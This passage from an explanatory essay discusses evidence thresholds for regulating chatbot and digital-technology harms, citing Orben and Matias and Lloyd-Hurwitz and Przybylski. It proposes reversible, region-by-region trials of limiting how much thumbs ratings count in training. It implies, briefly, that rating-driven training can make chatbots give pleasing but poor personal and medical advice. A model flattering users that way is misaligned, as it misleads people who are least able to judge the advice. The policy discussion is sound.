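A company may replace its model several times during a year-long trial. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, want researchers to test possible remedies while they are still investigating the harm. According to the University of Cambridge, they propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", which expert or public panels could set for each case. Testing could begin with less evidence if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety testing secret.

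This would give companies a reason to cooperate, which they often lack now. But regulators might treat a low threshold for testing a remedy as a low threshold for imposing it. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) note that scientific organizations have reached different conclusions about social media and teenagers' mental health and recommended different policies. Panels on chatbots would probably disagree too, and a confident early rule could turn out to be wrong.

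The case for acting early is strongest when a measure takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Li and colleagues argue in their paper on accumulative AI risks that developers can test reversible safeguards while stronger evidence develops, but that more restrictive measures need better evidence of harm. A company could limit the weight of thumbs ratings now, or exclude from training the ratings of personal and medical advice, which users are least able to judge. It would still read complaints and correct the faults they reveal. If it introduced the limit in randomly chosen regions first, it could compare them with the other regions and withdraw the limit if people's beliefs, relationships or health were no better.
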